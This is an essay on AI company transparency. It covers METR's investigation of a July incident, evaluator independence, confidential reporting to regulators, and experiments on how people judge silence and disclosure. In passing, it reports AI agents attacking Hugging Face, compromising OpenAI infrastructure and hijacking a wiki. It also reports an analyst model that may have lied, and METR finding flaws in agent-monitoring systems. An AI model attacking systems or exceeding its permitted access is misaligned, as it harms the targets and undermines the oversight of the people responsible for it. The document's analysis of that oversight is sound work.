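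METR also tested whether the new set was complete. It took a random sample of 100 messages that agents had sent each other and looked for the transcripts of the agents that wrote them. It estimated from this that the agents in its data had produced well over 95 per cent of the relevant messages, and that the transcripts, many of which had gaps, covered a bit over 90 per cent of the activity. An investigator who had accepted the first 285 transcripts could not have made these estimates, and a reader given only the verdict would not have known to ask for them.

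OpenAI controlled much of what the investigators could see and publish. They could request data and spoke to nine of its researchers, but they could not search its systems themselves. Nor could they question the main model involved, which OpenAI said was also off limits to its own researchers. METR's private report to OpenAI quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning, but OpenAI limited the public version to thirty, citing intellectual property. METR paraphrased others in curly brackets, so readers can at least tell where they are relying on METR's wording.

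METR had secured the right to describe the general scope and terms of the investigation, but OpenAI could redact any other non-public information. METR states on the report's first page that OpenAI made no redactions that mattered to the conclusions beyond those the report points out. METR also revised the report's structure, emphasis and tone after comments from OpenAI.

The agreed scope probably hid more than the redactions did. METR answered seven questions about a period that ended on 13 July, which left out the agents' later compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure. It did not examine whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern, how training had produced it, or whether OpenAI's safeguards and planned repairs were adequate. A regulator would most want answers to those questions. One of the seven, whether the test had contributed to the behaviour, was included at OpenAI's request.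 It was a fair question, but its answer could shift some of the blame away from the company's models.

The investigators also had far too many transcripts to read themselves. They used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models, mostly to have GPT-5.6 Sol analyse the transcripts. Agents running on that model had taken part in the attack. METR found that the model made errors and often adopted the viewpoint of the agents it was reviewing, and could not rule out that it had lied. Using models from several companies might have reduced this risk, since they would be less likely to share biases.

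These admissions make the report more credible as an account of what happened in one week of July, but they also show how little it could establish about OpenAI's safety practices in general. The published summary of WilmerHale's review of Altman's dismissal included much less information about how the lawyers reached their conclusions.

### Ajeya Cotra's case for publishing the evidence

A month later, in the personal essay *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argued that evaluators should publish as much as they can of the evidence behind their conclusions. The companies and their critics had been discussing how evaluators could verify promises to slow down or audit compliance with safety policies. Cotra considered this premature, because companies' claims about the risk of losing control of AI are too vague for anyone to verify or disprove, and there are no settled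 methods for measuring that risk. In Cotra's view, evaluators should therefore work more like scientists, forming hypotheses about the risk and looking for ways to test them.

Cotra expects that if the results were published in detail, companies could learn enough about each other's safety work to try it on their own systems. They find it hard to share such details in private, for legal and social reasons, so they mostly learn about rivals from public documents. Scientists outside the industry could also join the argument about safety standards. They would suffer from a catastrophe as much as anyone but have less to gain from moving fast, so Cotra expects them to strike a different balance between safety and speed.

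Above all, outsiders could judge the evaluators. They cannot tell how well an evaluator investigated a company if it publishes only a verdict. If it also has to explain its evidence and methods, other scientists can see which evaluators are competent and willing to criticise, and companies will find it harder to get away with hiring friendly ones. Readers could then estimate q in the formula above from the evaluator's work instead of guessing it from its connections. They would still have to trust that the evaluator was not lying outright, but they would no longer depend on its judgement about difficult scientific questions.

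The benefit to other companies is the hardest to obtain, because a description detailed enough for a rival to copy a safety technique may also reveal how the company trains its models. Companies therefore often most want to protect the evidence that would be most useful to the industry. To judge an evaluator, readers need only know how it chose its sample, what it could not see and how it reached its conclusions, and little of that would help a competitor.

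Cotra concedes that no investigation can publish everything and uses METR's as an example. It included an appendix on methods but not the investigators' code or the instructions they gave to their AI analysts. She still thought that for a careful reader, "your interpretation of what it means is about as good as mine". That seems too generous, because METR found that changing the instructions partly fixed the AI analysts' mistakes, so the missing instructions could have affected the results. The investigators also worked with about 1,300 full transcripts, while readers saw thirty direct quotations. Readers can judge for themselves whether METR was careful, but on many points about the agents they have to accept its interpretation.

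Other people cannot always repeat published work, either. Nobody outside OpenAI can rerun the July incident, for example. EconoTimes reported that Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, warned in October that evaluators' inconsistent methods make their results hard to compare, and that repeating a test may require the model itself.

### Who decides what evaluators may publish

In September 2026 Amodei said that outside evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control", and a few days later OpenAI promised them "editorial independence". In October, Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026) reported that both Anthropic and OpenAI had been seeking significant control over what evaluators could publish. Its sources, two unnamed people familiar with the talks, said the companies feared that evaluators working in their offices might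 take trade secrets to rivals.

Until at least 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI wanted strict control over what outside evaluators published, according to *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026). By 8 October, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have progressed. Anthropic said that evaluators it had worked with before chose their own methods and decided what to publish, but that it kept the right to review and approve reports by new firms while they learned how its models worked. OpenAI denied wanting to approve whole reports. It said it usually removed secret details and that evaluators could say when it had made large cuts.

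Anthropic's reply confirms part of the story, since a right to approve a report is editorial control even if it is temporary. It is also awkward that Anthropic can block reports from a firm it has never worked with before, since such a firm might reassure people who think that METR is too close to the companies.

The companies and evaluators also discussed having company employees watch the evaluators at work, and barring anyone placed at one company from working at another at the same time. Both measures would protect secrets, but researchers may say less to an evaluator when a colleague is watching. An evaluator confined to one company cannot compare it with others, as METR did in its pilot study of four, and may come to depend on that company for all its work.

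A separate source told Reuters that information companies consider crucial intellectual property can overlap with what an evaluator needs to judge a model's risk. In some cases, then, a rule cannot protect trade secrets without hiding safety findings, and someone has to decide which matters more. Anthropic makes that decision under its terms with METR.

Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, a policy research nonprofit, disputes the trade-secret objection. She said nuclear and aviation companies also have intellectual property to protect, but outsiders still get access to their systems. Her comparison is a good answer to the claim that access is impossible but a weaker argument for publication, because an inspector can see a reactor's design without being free to publish it.

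OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. According to Apollo's announcement, quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including evidence behind its conclusions, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. It can publish information based on conversations with employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, but Apollo can disclose that OpenAI refused to confirm something.

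Allowing an evaluator to report a refusal makes it harder for a company to withhold findings unnoticed. A reader who learns that OpenAI declined to confirm a particular finding knows that the finding exists and who is withholding it, which is far more than they would learn if the paragraph were simply removed. The terms are a clear improvement on the approval OpenAI required in October 2025. Mowshowitz nonetheless argued that they fell short of Altman's 12 September pledge to give evaluators the same access as employees. METR's first assessment, for example, covers OpenAI's largest training run of one kind, and METR can set its own priorities only within that run and the access agreed for it.

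### Confidential reports to regulators

Evaluators see what companies agree to show them. Governments can require disclosure without making it public, and several have started to. California's SB 53 requires developers to assess and manage catastrophic risks from the models they use internally, and to submit quarterly summaries of those assessments. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI asks for reports on how a company has used a model and expects to use it, including to develop other models. Under New York's RAISE Act, developers also report to regulators in private.

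Internal use matters because companies now rely on their strongest models for research long before the public can try them, if it ever can. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues point out in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) that neither SB 53 nor the European code specifies what companies should disclose about internal use. In April they proposed a list covering what the models can do, what the company uses them for, which safeguards it has and who may use them. The list includes how long models work without human direction and what proportion of changes to the company's training systems a human expert reviews.

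To address the secrecy problem, the paper proposes publishing summaries and giving the details to regulators or evaluators. For example, a company could tell the public that its models write code and produce training data, but tell only a regulator where in the training process they do so. Some facts could go to regulators first and to the public after a short delay. The paper admits that this cannot protect a company from embarrassment, since a regulator may dislike what it reads. This is hardly a defect, because the reports are useful to a regulator only if they can contain alarming information.

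Confidential reports can still leave the public without basic information. Fortune (2026) reported in September that the European Commission had received a report from OpenAI about an incident in which its agents hijacked a German wiki. The Commission would not say when it had received the report. According to Fortune, the EU's AI Act requires companies to report serious incidents within 15 days and the most severe within two, so outsiders could not tell whether OpenAI had met its deadline. Publishing the date would not have helped a hacker or a rival. American legislators had even less information. Representative Pat Ryan said that he and a colleague had asked OpenAI whether it knew of other cases like the Hugging Face attack, and that it had refused to answer.

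Confidential reporting gives officials grounds to act, but it builds public trust only if people already trust the officials or the officials publish something about what they receive. A regulator could state each quarter which companies reported on time and whether it found the reports adequate, while keeping the contents secret.

### Are the evaluators independent?

Critics usually object that METR and similar organisations are too close to the companies they examine. Many people in AI safety organisations have worked at OpenAI or Anthropic, including METR's founder, Beth Barnes, who was a researcher at OpenAI. Evaluators may also hope to work at the companies later. They use the companies' models for free and need the companies' permission to examine them again.

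METR has handled its funding better than the objection suggests. It relies mainly on donations, has not accepted funding from AI companies, and cannot take donations from employees of the leading ones. This is stricter than the rule Barnes once described on a forum, which excluded only senior decision-makers and kept employees' donations below half of METR's funding. In August 2026 METR announced that it had raised about $71 million in commitments over six months. The $400,000 of free model use at OpenAI is small by comparison, and METR could presumably have paid for it.

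Others think evaluators should charge. Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) argues that they deserve fair compensation, as in larger and better-established industries. Payment would let more organisations do the work, since few can raise $71 million from donors. But a company can stop paying an evaluator whose reports it dislikes. A pooled fund would remove much of that danger if someone other than the company chose the evaluator. If each company still chose its own, it could punish criticism just as easily by picking someone else next time.

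Access is a more serious problem than money, because no donor can buy it. In a footnote to the July investigation, METR admitted its investigators had been conscious that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders after future incidents, and that this had affected their judgement calls while drafting, editing and agreeing redactions. METR stood by its substantive conclusions and deserves credit for the disclosure, but the footnote is direct evidence that dependence on a company can influence a report even when the company pays nothing.

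METR also appears willing to criticise AI companies. In March 2026 it reported that one of its staff had spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's systems for monitoring its own AI agents and had found several new vulnerabilities. In October it reported a similar exercise at OpenAI, with similar results. These reports are some evidence of its independence, but companies may welcome a list of flaws they can fix. Telling a company publicly that it should not release a model on which it had spent billions would be a harder test.

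The most useful safeguard would be to give evaluators a legal right of access after serious incidents, so that a company could not shut them out of the next investigation for writing a harsh report. Anthropic has compared its arrangement with METR to resident bank examiners, who work inside the banks they oversee. But bank examiners work for a regulator, and the bank cannot ask them to leave. The same law could let a neutral referee settle disputes over redactions, since the company has an interest in interpreting its categories of sensitive information broadly.

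Shared staff are harder to avoid, because most people who know how to examine these models learned it at the companies or alongside them. Evaluators could bar staff from investigating a recent employer or holding its shares, and require them to wait before taking a job there. They could also disclose these connections in each report. Anthropic aims to propose by 15 December 2026 how governments could support evaluators' funding, access and independence. Its own contracts let it choose its examiners and rule on its own redactions, and such a proposal would have to end both powers.

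## How people judge a refusal to explain

When an organisation refuses to explain a decision and no examiner has looked into it, outsiders have only the refusal to go on. In experiments by psychologists and economists, people usually think worse of someone who refuses to answer, but they don't always believe the worst about what that person is hiding. These results don't fit very well with either the unravelling argument, by which outsiders should take the refusal as a sign of the worst, or the hope of people who defend silence that outsiders will wait for the facts.

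### An accused applicant and an accused chief executive

Ferrin and colleagues compared reticence (neither confirming nor denying an allegation) with apology and denial in two experiments. In the first, 102 graduate business students in the western United States played a manager hiring a senior tax accountant. They watched a taped interview in which the recruiter told the applicant that her last employer had accused her of filing an incorrect tax return. Half of the students heard an allegation about her integrity, that she had deliberately understated a client's income. The other half heard an allegation about her competence, that she had not known the tax rules well enough.

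The applicant, played by an actor, then gave one of three replies. She took responsibility and promised it would not happen again, denied the allegation and blamed office politics, or declined to confirm or deny it, saying the matter was complex and should stay between her and her old firm. The students rated her integrity, how much risk they would take in relying on her, and whether they would hire her.

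In the second experiment, 241 undergraduates in Singapore followed news reports about a fictional chief executive. He had persuaded his staff to accept a 10 per cent pay cut by promising to give up stock worth about a tenth of his own pay. A month later a newspaper, citing anonymous insiders, reported that he had received the stock anyway because his contract did not allow the company to take it back. The versions differed in whether he had known this when he made the promise. Depending on the version, he then apologised, denied the report, or said that legal issues prevented him from confirming or denying it.

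The table gives the average ratings, with higher numbers meaning more trust.

| Allegation | Reply | Applicant's integrity | Willingness to rely on applicant | Willingness to hire applicant | Chief executive's integrity | Willingness to rely on chief executive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dishonesty | Apology | 2.22 | 2.96 | 3.06 | 2.27 | 2.39 |
| Dishonesty | Denial | 4.41 | 3.51 | 4.29 | 2.81 | 2.83 |
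| Dishonesty | Reticence | 3.57 | 3.20 | 3.29 | 2.49 | 2.82 |
| Incompetence | Apology | 4.98 | 3.57 | 4.47 | 4.70 | 3.70 |
| Incompetence | Denial | 4.21 | 3.00 | 3.94 | 3.99 | 3.43 |
| Incompetence | Reticence | 4.17 | 3.26 | 3.89 | 3.60 | 3.03 |

Denial worked best against an allegation of dishonesty, and apology against one of incompetence. In the view of Ferrin and colleagues, this is because people take one dishonest act as the sign of a dishonest person, so admitting to it does lasting damage. People also know that competent people sometimes make mistakes, so someone who admits to one and promises to do better loses little trust. A reticent person neither denies guilt nor promises to improve. Ferrin and colleagues concluded that reticence is "usually if not always suboptimal", and roughly as bad as whichever of denial and apology works worse.

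The averages support the first part of that conclusion better than the second. The applicant who refused to discuss the false tax return scored 3.57 for integrity, while the one who confessed scored 2.22. If the students had read her refusal as guilt, the two scores should have been close. In Singapore, students were about as willing to rely on the chief executive when he refused to answer an allegation of dishonesty (2.82) as when he denied it (2.83), and less willing when he apologised (2.39).

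Silence did the accused man the most harm when the allegation was incompetence. Students were then less willing to rely on him (3.03) than if he had denied it (3.43) or apologised (3.70). Ferrin and colleagues averaged the scores across both kinds of allegation. Silence scored 2.92 and the worse of the other two replies to each allegation scored 2.91, and they counted this near-tie as support for their conclusion. But silence scored 0.43 higher than the worse reply when the allegation was dishonesty and 0.40 lower when it was incompetence. It is safer to conclude that silence is a bad answer to a charge of incompetence and a middling one to a charge of dishonesty. Even that is tentative, since each average in the first experiment comes from fewer than twenty people.

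An allegation does much of its damage before anyone replies to it. In a pilot study, 36 other students lowered their rating of the applicant's integrity from 4.93 to 2.93 as soon as they heard the allegation of a deliberate false return, although the recruiter had only hearsay. Ferrin and colleagues cite work by the psychologist Daniel Gilbert suggesting that people believe a statement as they take it in, and reject it later only if they have the time and a reason to. Someone who refuses to comment gives listeners no reason to reject the allegation.

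Neither experiment established whether the allegation was true, so the students could not tell a guilty applicant from an innocent one, and a denial would have helped both equally. Ferrin and colleagues also mention earlier studies in which political candidates made a better impression by denying sexual or financial misconduct than by admitting it. A company that took these results as advice would apologise for its mistakes but falsely deny any dishonesty. That would win it more trust while making it less trustworthy, so safety advocates should not always want the reply that wins the most trust.

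### "No comment"

Companies in trouble often say even less than that chief executive did. After a crash in one of its cars killed a California highway patrol officer, Toyota said it was "unable to comment on this tragic accident" until it knew all the facts. Kellogg Insight's *The Sounds of Silence* (2010) describes five experiments by Eric Luis Uhlmann and colleagues on how people react to such statements.

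Participants read a news story about an invented scandal. In four experiments the scandal was sexual harassment at a large drinks company, and in the fifth it was a harmful additive in another company's food. The company either replied defensively, said "no comment", or gave what the researchers called an engaged reply. In the harassment story, the engaged reply was a firm statement that the company did not tolerate inappropriate behaviour and would take the allegations seriously.

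In the first two experiments, participants either rated the company on a form or wrote down the first three words that came to mind. They thought better of the company after the engaged reply, and about equally badly of it after the defensive reply and the refusal to comment. In the fourth, participants tasted the company's bottled water. They drank less of it and liked it less if the company had been defensive or had declined to comment. In the fifth, the replies had a similar effect on how attractive participants found the food company's logo.

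In the third experiment, executives predicted the public's reaction. They expected "no comment" to do better than a defensive reply and worse than an engaged one, but it did no better than the defensive reply. Daniel Diermeier, one of the researchers, thinks executives expect the public to reserve judgement because people generally assume that others trust them. He said the public trusts companies much less than it trusts individuals.

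In the engaged reply, the company did not reveal whether any harassment had occurred. Participants responded to a company that sounded concerned, which it could do whether or not it planned to investigate. The experiments are therefore good evidence that people judge a company more harshly for saying "no comment", but poor evidence that organisations need to publish their reasons to avoid this. OpenAI's July 2025 statement about delaying a model for safety tests was also an engaged reply in this sense.

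These results are also hard to reconcile with Ferrin and colleagues' experiments, in which denial helped, because a defensive company did no better than a silent one. One possible reason is that people are less inclined to believe a company than a job applicant. Another is that the applicant and the chief executive also explained where the allegations against them came from. She blamed office politics, and he accused employee representatives of misrepresenting the facts to challenge his leadership. These explanations may account for some of the trust they regained.

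Consumers can react badly to a company's silence even when nobody has accused it of anything. *When Corporate Silence Is Costly* (Qin, Luo and colleagues, 2024) documents negative consumer reactions to companies that kept quiet about contentious social issues. Those companies declined to take a side, though, which is different from declining to explain something they had done.

### When people trust silence too much

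The experiments by Jin, Luca and Martin seem to contradict all this, because their participants were too generous to people who withheld information. The game tested unravelling directly. At a Harvard laboratory, 324 people played 45 rounds in pairs, with new partners drawn at random each time. In every round, a computer showed one player, the sender, a secret number from 1 to 5. The sender could either report it truthfully or say nothing. The other player, the receiver, then guessed the number. Receivers earned more for accurate guesses, and senders earned more when the receiver guessed high.

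If everyone reasoned as the theory assumes, senders would report every number above 1, and receivers would guess 1 whenever a sender said nothing. Senders reported more than 90 per cent of their 4s and 5s and more than 80 per cent of their 3s, but only 44.5 per cent of their 2s and 11 per cent of their 1s. When the sender was silent, receivers who never learned the true number guessed about 2.2 or 2.3 on average. Senders with a 2 were therefore right to stay silent, since reporting it would usually have brought a lower guess.

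Receivers knew that senders almost never reported a 1, but they underestimated how often senders reported a 2 or a 3. As a result, they overestimated the chance that a silent sender had one of those numbers. In a version with numbers from 1 to 10, they guessed 3.4 for withheld numbers that averaged 2.6. Raising the payoffs tenfold did not make receivers noticeably better at guessing, so they were not simply being careless.

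Receivers became more sceptical when they repeatedly found out that they had guessed too high. In some sessions, players learned the secret number after each round, and receivers' average guess about a silent sender fell to 1.9. Jin and colleagues found almost no overestimation in the last 15 rounds of these sessions. Showing people statistics on how often senders had reported each number made no significant difference, even though they could have used the statistics to work out the average withheld number exactly.

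The public gets very little feedback of this kind about AI companies. Someone who hears that a company has delayed a model may not find out why for months, if ever. Journalists and former employees who follow one company for years have more chances to learn what it withheld. If the laboratory results apply here, these observers will be more suspicious than the general public the next time the company refuses to explain something, and they will have better reason to be.

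### Judging the person who refuses

The two sets of results are consistent once people's guesses about the hidden fact are separated from their judgements of the person hiding it. John, Barasz and Norton (2016), in *Hiding personal information reveals the worst*, separated the two in seven experiments on people who decline to answer personal questions.

In the first experiment, participants chose between two possible dates who had filled in a questionnaire about how often they did bad things, such as stealing, committing insurance fraud and not telling partners about a sexually transmitted disease. One had given the same answer to all five questions. The other had given that answer to three and ticked "Choose not to answer" for the other two. According to Discover's *We Don't Trust People Who Withhold Personal Information*, almost 80 per cent preferred the person who had answered everything,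 and the preference held even when that person admitted to doing these things frequently.

Another experiment used a job application that asked for the lowest grade the candidate had ever received on a final exam. One candidate wrote "F" and the other declined to answer. Although the second could not have done worse than an F, 89 per cent of participants would have hired the first. Harvard Gazette's *Research gives edge to fessing up* (2016), an interview with Leslie John, reports that participants guessed the missing grade was significantly higher than an F, so suspicion about the grade alone does not explain why they trusted the second candidate less.

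Players in Jin and colleagues' game were too generous to silent senders, while newspaper readers were hard on silent companies. This may be because the readers were judging character and the players were not. The players had to guess a number and had no reason to care about an anonymous partner's character. Saying nothing was also one of the game's two ordinary moves. The readers were judging a company that the press had asked about a scandal. An organisation that refuses to explain itself may therefore lose trust even if nobody imagines that its secret is especially bad.

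John's team also tested whether people would act on their distrust. One player received $5 and could send any part of it to a partner. The experimenters tripled whatever the player sent, and the partner decided how much to return. Players sent less to partners who had declined to answer personal questions, and so got less back. The experimenters had picked at random which partners would decline, so a refusal was no evidence of how generous a partner was, and those partners had done nothing to deserve being punished for it.

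Resentment may be part of the reason. *Unequal treatment toward copartisans versus non-copartisans is reduced*, a study of American voters, used a similar money game in which some partners learned the participant's party but withheld their own. One Democrat "felt slighted" and sent little. Another assumed the partner was a Republican who expected to be punished for it, and took the silence as a sign of distrust. These are only individual comments, but they suggest that secrecy can also harm cooperation by making people feel slighted or distrusted. Staff who have been open with their employer may take an unexplained decision as a sign that the employer does not trust them.

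People who withhold information often don't expect others to trust them less for it. When John and colleagues asked people to imagine applying for a job that asked about past drug use, 70 per cent thought it better not to answer than to admit it. Others, playing the employer, preferred the applicant who admitted it. John suggests that people learn to fear disclosure because they can see a listener's shock, whereas nobody tells them when their silence has lost them trust. The senders in Jin and colleagues' game, by contrast, predicted receivers' guesses accurately. People may be able to predict what others will infer about a withheld fact but not what others will think of them for withholding it.

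Withholding information reduces trust mainly when someone has asked a direct question. John points out that an interviewer who never asks about drugs will not notice that a candidate didn't mention them. So a company that quietly drops a product may lose less trust than one that refuses to tell a reporter why it dropped one, even if both withhold the same information. An organisation concerned only with trust would therefore benefit from avoiding such questions.

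### When secrecy makes information look better

Secrecy can also help an organisation. Travers, Van Boven and Judd ran three experiments on how Americans judge information about foreign policy, reported in *The Secrecy Heuristic* (2014). In the first, participants gave secret information more weight than public information when making recommendations about foreign political candidates. In the second, they rated documents supposedly written by the State Department and the National Security Council as better when they were secret. Two of the researchers related this in The New York Times to the debate over the National Security Agency's collection of phone and internet records, and warned that people overvalue secret information "simply because it is secret".

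The participants in these experiments had read the secret material, so the effect applies most directly to people who are shown an organisation's secrets. A legislator who reads a confidential safety assessment, or a director who sees a private memo, may find it more convincing than the same text printed in a newspaper. Nobody can know whether secrecy made Ilya Sutskever's memo more persuasive to OpenAI's directors, but people who receive secret evidence have good reason to ask whether they would find it as convincing if it were public.

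Partial disclosure may work in a similar way. *Unnamed but Reassuring* (2024) reports two survey experiments on nationally representative samples about officials who reveal foreign policy secrets anonymously. Such disclosures can increase public support for using force, because people infer that the policy is succeeding. People already expect the United States government to have real secrets, an advantage that an AI company's board lacks. The anonymous briefing to Axios after Altman's dismissal won OpenAI's board little support.

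### Whether explaining the silence helps

People can accept that someone has a right to stay silent and still trust them less for doing so. In Ferrin and colleagues' experiments, an applicant and a chief executive both explained their silence without giving away the secret. The applicant cited confidentiality, and the chief executive cited legal issues. Participants in Singapore rated how legitimate and appropriate the chief executive's refusal was, and the median was 4.33 on a seven-point scale, slightly above the middle. Even so, his refusal never earned him more trust than the best reply available.

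Riddington (2015), in the University of Tasmania thesis *Responding to a trust violation*, tested whether a refusal to respond would work better if the reason for it were clearer. The 162 participants read about an accused person who apologised, denied the allegation, or refused to respond and gave an unambiguous reason. Refusing was less effective than the other two replies, whatever the type of allegation. The participants then saw evidence that the person was guilty and answered the same questions again. Even then, the person who had refused to respond had no advantage over the one who had denied the allegation. This is discouraging for anyone who stays silent because they are unwilling to lie.

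Riddington's thesis shows that giving a reason for silence does not make it as good as answering with an apology or a denial. Riddington did not compare explained silence with unexplained silence, so giving a reason could still be better than giving none, and two other studies suggest that it can be.

John and colleagues told some participants that a computer fault had removed some of a date's answers. Participants judged such dates less harshly than those who had chosen not to answer, though they still preferred dates with complete answers. The participants had no reason to suspect that the fault was an excuse. An organisation that says its lawyers or a confidentiality agreement will not let it speak has to overcome that suspicion. It would be more convincing if someone else, such as a court or the person it was protecting, confirmed the restriction.

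People's reactions also depend on which reason is given. *Public Reactions to Secret Negotiations in International Politics* (Myrick, 2023) reports a survey experiment with American adults that varied a government's stated reason for negotiating in secret. Respondents generally disliked secrecy, but they accepted it more readily if the talks involved sensitive information or if secrecy made an agreement more likely, and less readily if the government wanted to avoid criticism at home. Someone accused of wrongdoing has an obvious motive to invent a respectable reason, but the government in Myrick's experiment was not answering an allegation. This may be why reasons made more difference there than in Ferrin and colleagues' experiments.

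By this standard, Anthropic had a good reason not to describe unfixed software flaws in April 2026, because the information was sensitive and withholding it protected other people. Its promise to publish the details by a deadline should also have helped, but these experiments did not test deadlines.

### When the silent party is the accuser

Most of these studies concern someone who refuses to answer an accusation or a personal question. When OpenAI's directors dismissed Sam Altman, they were instead refusing to support an accusation they had made themselves.

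Almost all of OpenAI's employees demanded Altman's return soon after the directors publicly accused him of not being candid. In Ferrin and colleagues' pilot study, by contrast, a few words of hearsay were enough to lower an applicant's integrity rating by two points. The students in the study had never met the applicant and had nothing to lose by doubting her, whereas the employees knew Altman and had jobs and equity at stake. People who already trust the accused have a reason to reject an allegation, and it is easier to reject when the accuser offers no evidence.

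Brad Lightcap's memo to staff, which denied any malfeasance, also helped Altman. In the experiments, denial was the most effective reply to an allegation of dishonesty, and this denial came from a colleague speaking for the company. The directors gave no example to contradict it.

Once employees began to ask whether the dismissal was a coup, the directors were accused as well, so the experiments apply to them more directly. They faced a direct question from an audience that expected an answer. The applicant and the chief executive had both given a specific alternative explanation with their denials, but the later denials that safety was the motive did not include one.

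The experiments also leave out much that matters in a long relationship. Ferrin and colleagues acknowledge that reputation, existing relationships and professional norms probably change how people respond to a refusal. A regulator that has dealt with a company for years can compare its silence with its past conduct and ask again. The experiments most closely resemble a single, direct question from someone with little other information, such as Representative Pat Ryan's question to OpenAI about other cases like the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI's refusal to answer may have lost it Ryan's trust whether or not there were other cases to hide.

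## Whether more disclosure raises trust

An organisation that refuses to answer a direct question usually loses some trust, but it won't necessarily gain trust by publishing more. Most of the evidence is about governments, many of which began publishing more about themselves partly to gain citizens' trust. On average, citizens do trust governments more when they publish more, but only slightly.

### How large the effect is

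The meta-analysis *Can Sunlight Disperse Mistrust?* (2022) pooled 436 estimates from 49 studies of government transparency and found an average effect on citizens' trust of 0.13. If that figure is a correlation, differences in openness account for less than 2 per cent of the variation in trust (0.13² ≈ 0.017). If it is a difference between two groups, measured in standard deviations, a random person who had seen an open government would be more trusting than a random person who had seen a closed one about 54 times in 100, where 50 would mean no effect. On either reading, the effect is probably too small for a ministry that opened its files to notice in its poll ratings.

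The effect of disclosure on trust was weaker when governments published online and when they published information about how they made decisions. It also varied nonlinearly with how much they disclosed and how favourable the information was to them.

Many studies of this question ask the same people how open their government seems and how much they trust it, which makes openness look better than it is. Cheerful people tend to give higher answers to both questions than gloomy people do, so the answers are correlated even if openness does nothing. If a person's general outlook accounts for a share s of the variation in each answer, and nothing else connects the two, the correlation between them is s. An outlook that explained 13 per cent of the variation in each answer would therefore produce a correlation of 0.13.

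Ripamonti (2024), in *Essays on Transparency and Trust in Government*, reviewed 46 studies and found this problem, known as common-source bias, in 19 of them. Of those 19, 90 per cent reported that openness raised trust and none reported that it lowered trust. Of the other 27, ten found that openness raised trust, six found that it lowered trust, three found that it made no difference and eight had mixed results. Ripamonti counted findings without weighing their size, so this tally can't replace the figure of 0.13, but it suggests that any average that includes the flawed surveys is too high.

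### Experiments with government websites

Experiments avoid the problem because the researcher decides at random who sees what. The Dutch researcher Stephan Grimmelikhuijsen has run many of them. *Transparency and Trust in Government* (Grimmelikhuijsen and Meijer, 2016) describes one in which 570 people each saw one of three versions of a realistic government website. The first gave only general information about government. The second reported the results of air pollution policy late and in hard-to-follow language, and the third reported them promptly and clearly. Participants then rated the government organisation's competence, benevolence and honesty.

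People who said they knew a lot about the subject gave similar ratings whichever site they saw. Among people who knew little, the poor website lowered ratings of competence. The clear website raised ratings of benevolence, but only among people who both knew little and tended to distrust government. Ratings of honesty did not change significantly in any group, which gives little support for publishing information mainly to look honest.

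Grimmelikhuijsen and Meijer expected people to fit new information to their existing views, so that trusting people would gain trust and distrustful people would lose it. On benevolence, they found the reverse. Crepaz and Arikan, whose Irish experiment Ripamonti summarises, did find the expected pattern when they gave people detailed figures on the government's handling of the pandemic. Trust rose among people who already trusted the government and fell among those who did not. The subject may explain the difference, since more people have strong feelings about a pandemic than about air quality reports. The Dutch result is also fragile, because the 570 participants were divided among three websites and four kinds of reader, with fewer than 50 in each group on average, and the sample as a whole showed no gain in benevolence. If the Irish pattern holds for AI, a long safety report would raise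 trust among a company's supporters and lower it among its critics.

Bad news also seems to lower trust more than good news raises it. In a South Korean experiment by Grimmelikhuijsen and others, participants who read that a policy against identity theft was failing trusted the government less, but those who read that it was working did not trust it more. An abstract quoted in DemocracySpot's *Does transparency lead to trust?* (2013) calls transparency a "hygiene factor" for a similar reason. People who find less of it than they expected may trust the government less, but those who find enough do not trust it more. The Dutch website experiment partly fits this pattern, because the poor site lowered trust and the good site raised it in only one group.

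People might value the right to see an organisation's records more than what the records contain. Grimmelikhuijsen, Piotrowski and Van Ryzin (2020) tested this idea in *Latent transparency and trust in government* by telling some Americans about the Freedom of Information Act, the law that lets anyone request federal records. This slightly lowered trust in government in one experiment and made no significant difference in the other. Perhaps a law that forces officials to release records reminds people that officials would rather not release them. An organisation probably won't gain much trust by merely announcing that its records are available on request.

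The clearest success in Ripamonti's review involved information that people could use. Cook and colleagues found that Americans who received a personal statement about Social Security, the state pension, knew more about the system and were more confident that it would pay them when they retired. Such a statement is unusual because it covers the reader's own earnings and expected pension, and the reader can check part of it from memory. An AI company could publish very little about its models that readers could check this way.

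### Telling people about a vaccine's drawbacks

Health authorities faced a harder choice in the COVID-19 pandemic, because frankness about the vaccines might discourage people from taking them. Petersen, Bor and colleagues studied the effects of such frankness in *Transparent communication about negative features of COVID-19 vaccines* (2021). According to Aarhus University's *Why we need to talk openly about vaccine side effects*, more than 13,000 people took part, half Danish and half American, and the researchers registered their plans in advance. Some participants read a vague, reassuring description of a vaccine, while others read a specific description of its good or bad features.

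People who read about the drawbacks were less willing to take the vaccine, but they trusted the health authorities more. The vague description did not make people more willing either, and it lowered trust and increased belief in conspiracy theories.

This is some of the best evidence that candour can raise trust, since the samples were large and the experiments covered two countries. It also shows that an authority that described the drawbacks would have persuaded fewer people during an epidemic, and some of those it failed to persuade could have died. In return, the authority would have gained trust that might help in the next emergency, but an experiment with a single text cannot establish whether that trust would last.

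British researchers found a smaller benefit. In April 2021 they randomly gave 2,928 adults one of three messages, according to The Communication Initiative. One came from the National Health Service's website and encouraged vaccination, and another, more balanced message set out benefits, risks and gaps in the evidence. According to a summary from the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health, the balanced message did not seem less trustworthy, and people with neutral or negative views of the vaccine found it slightly more trustworthy. As in the Dutch website experiment, openness helped most among people inclined to be suspicious.

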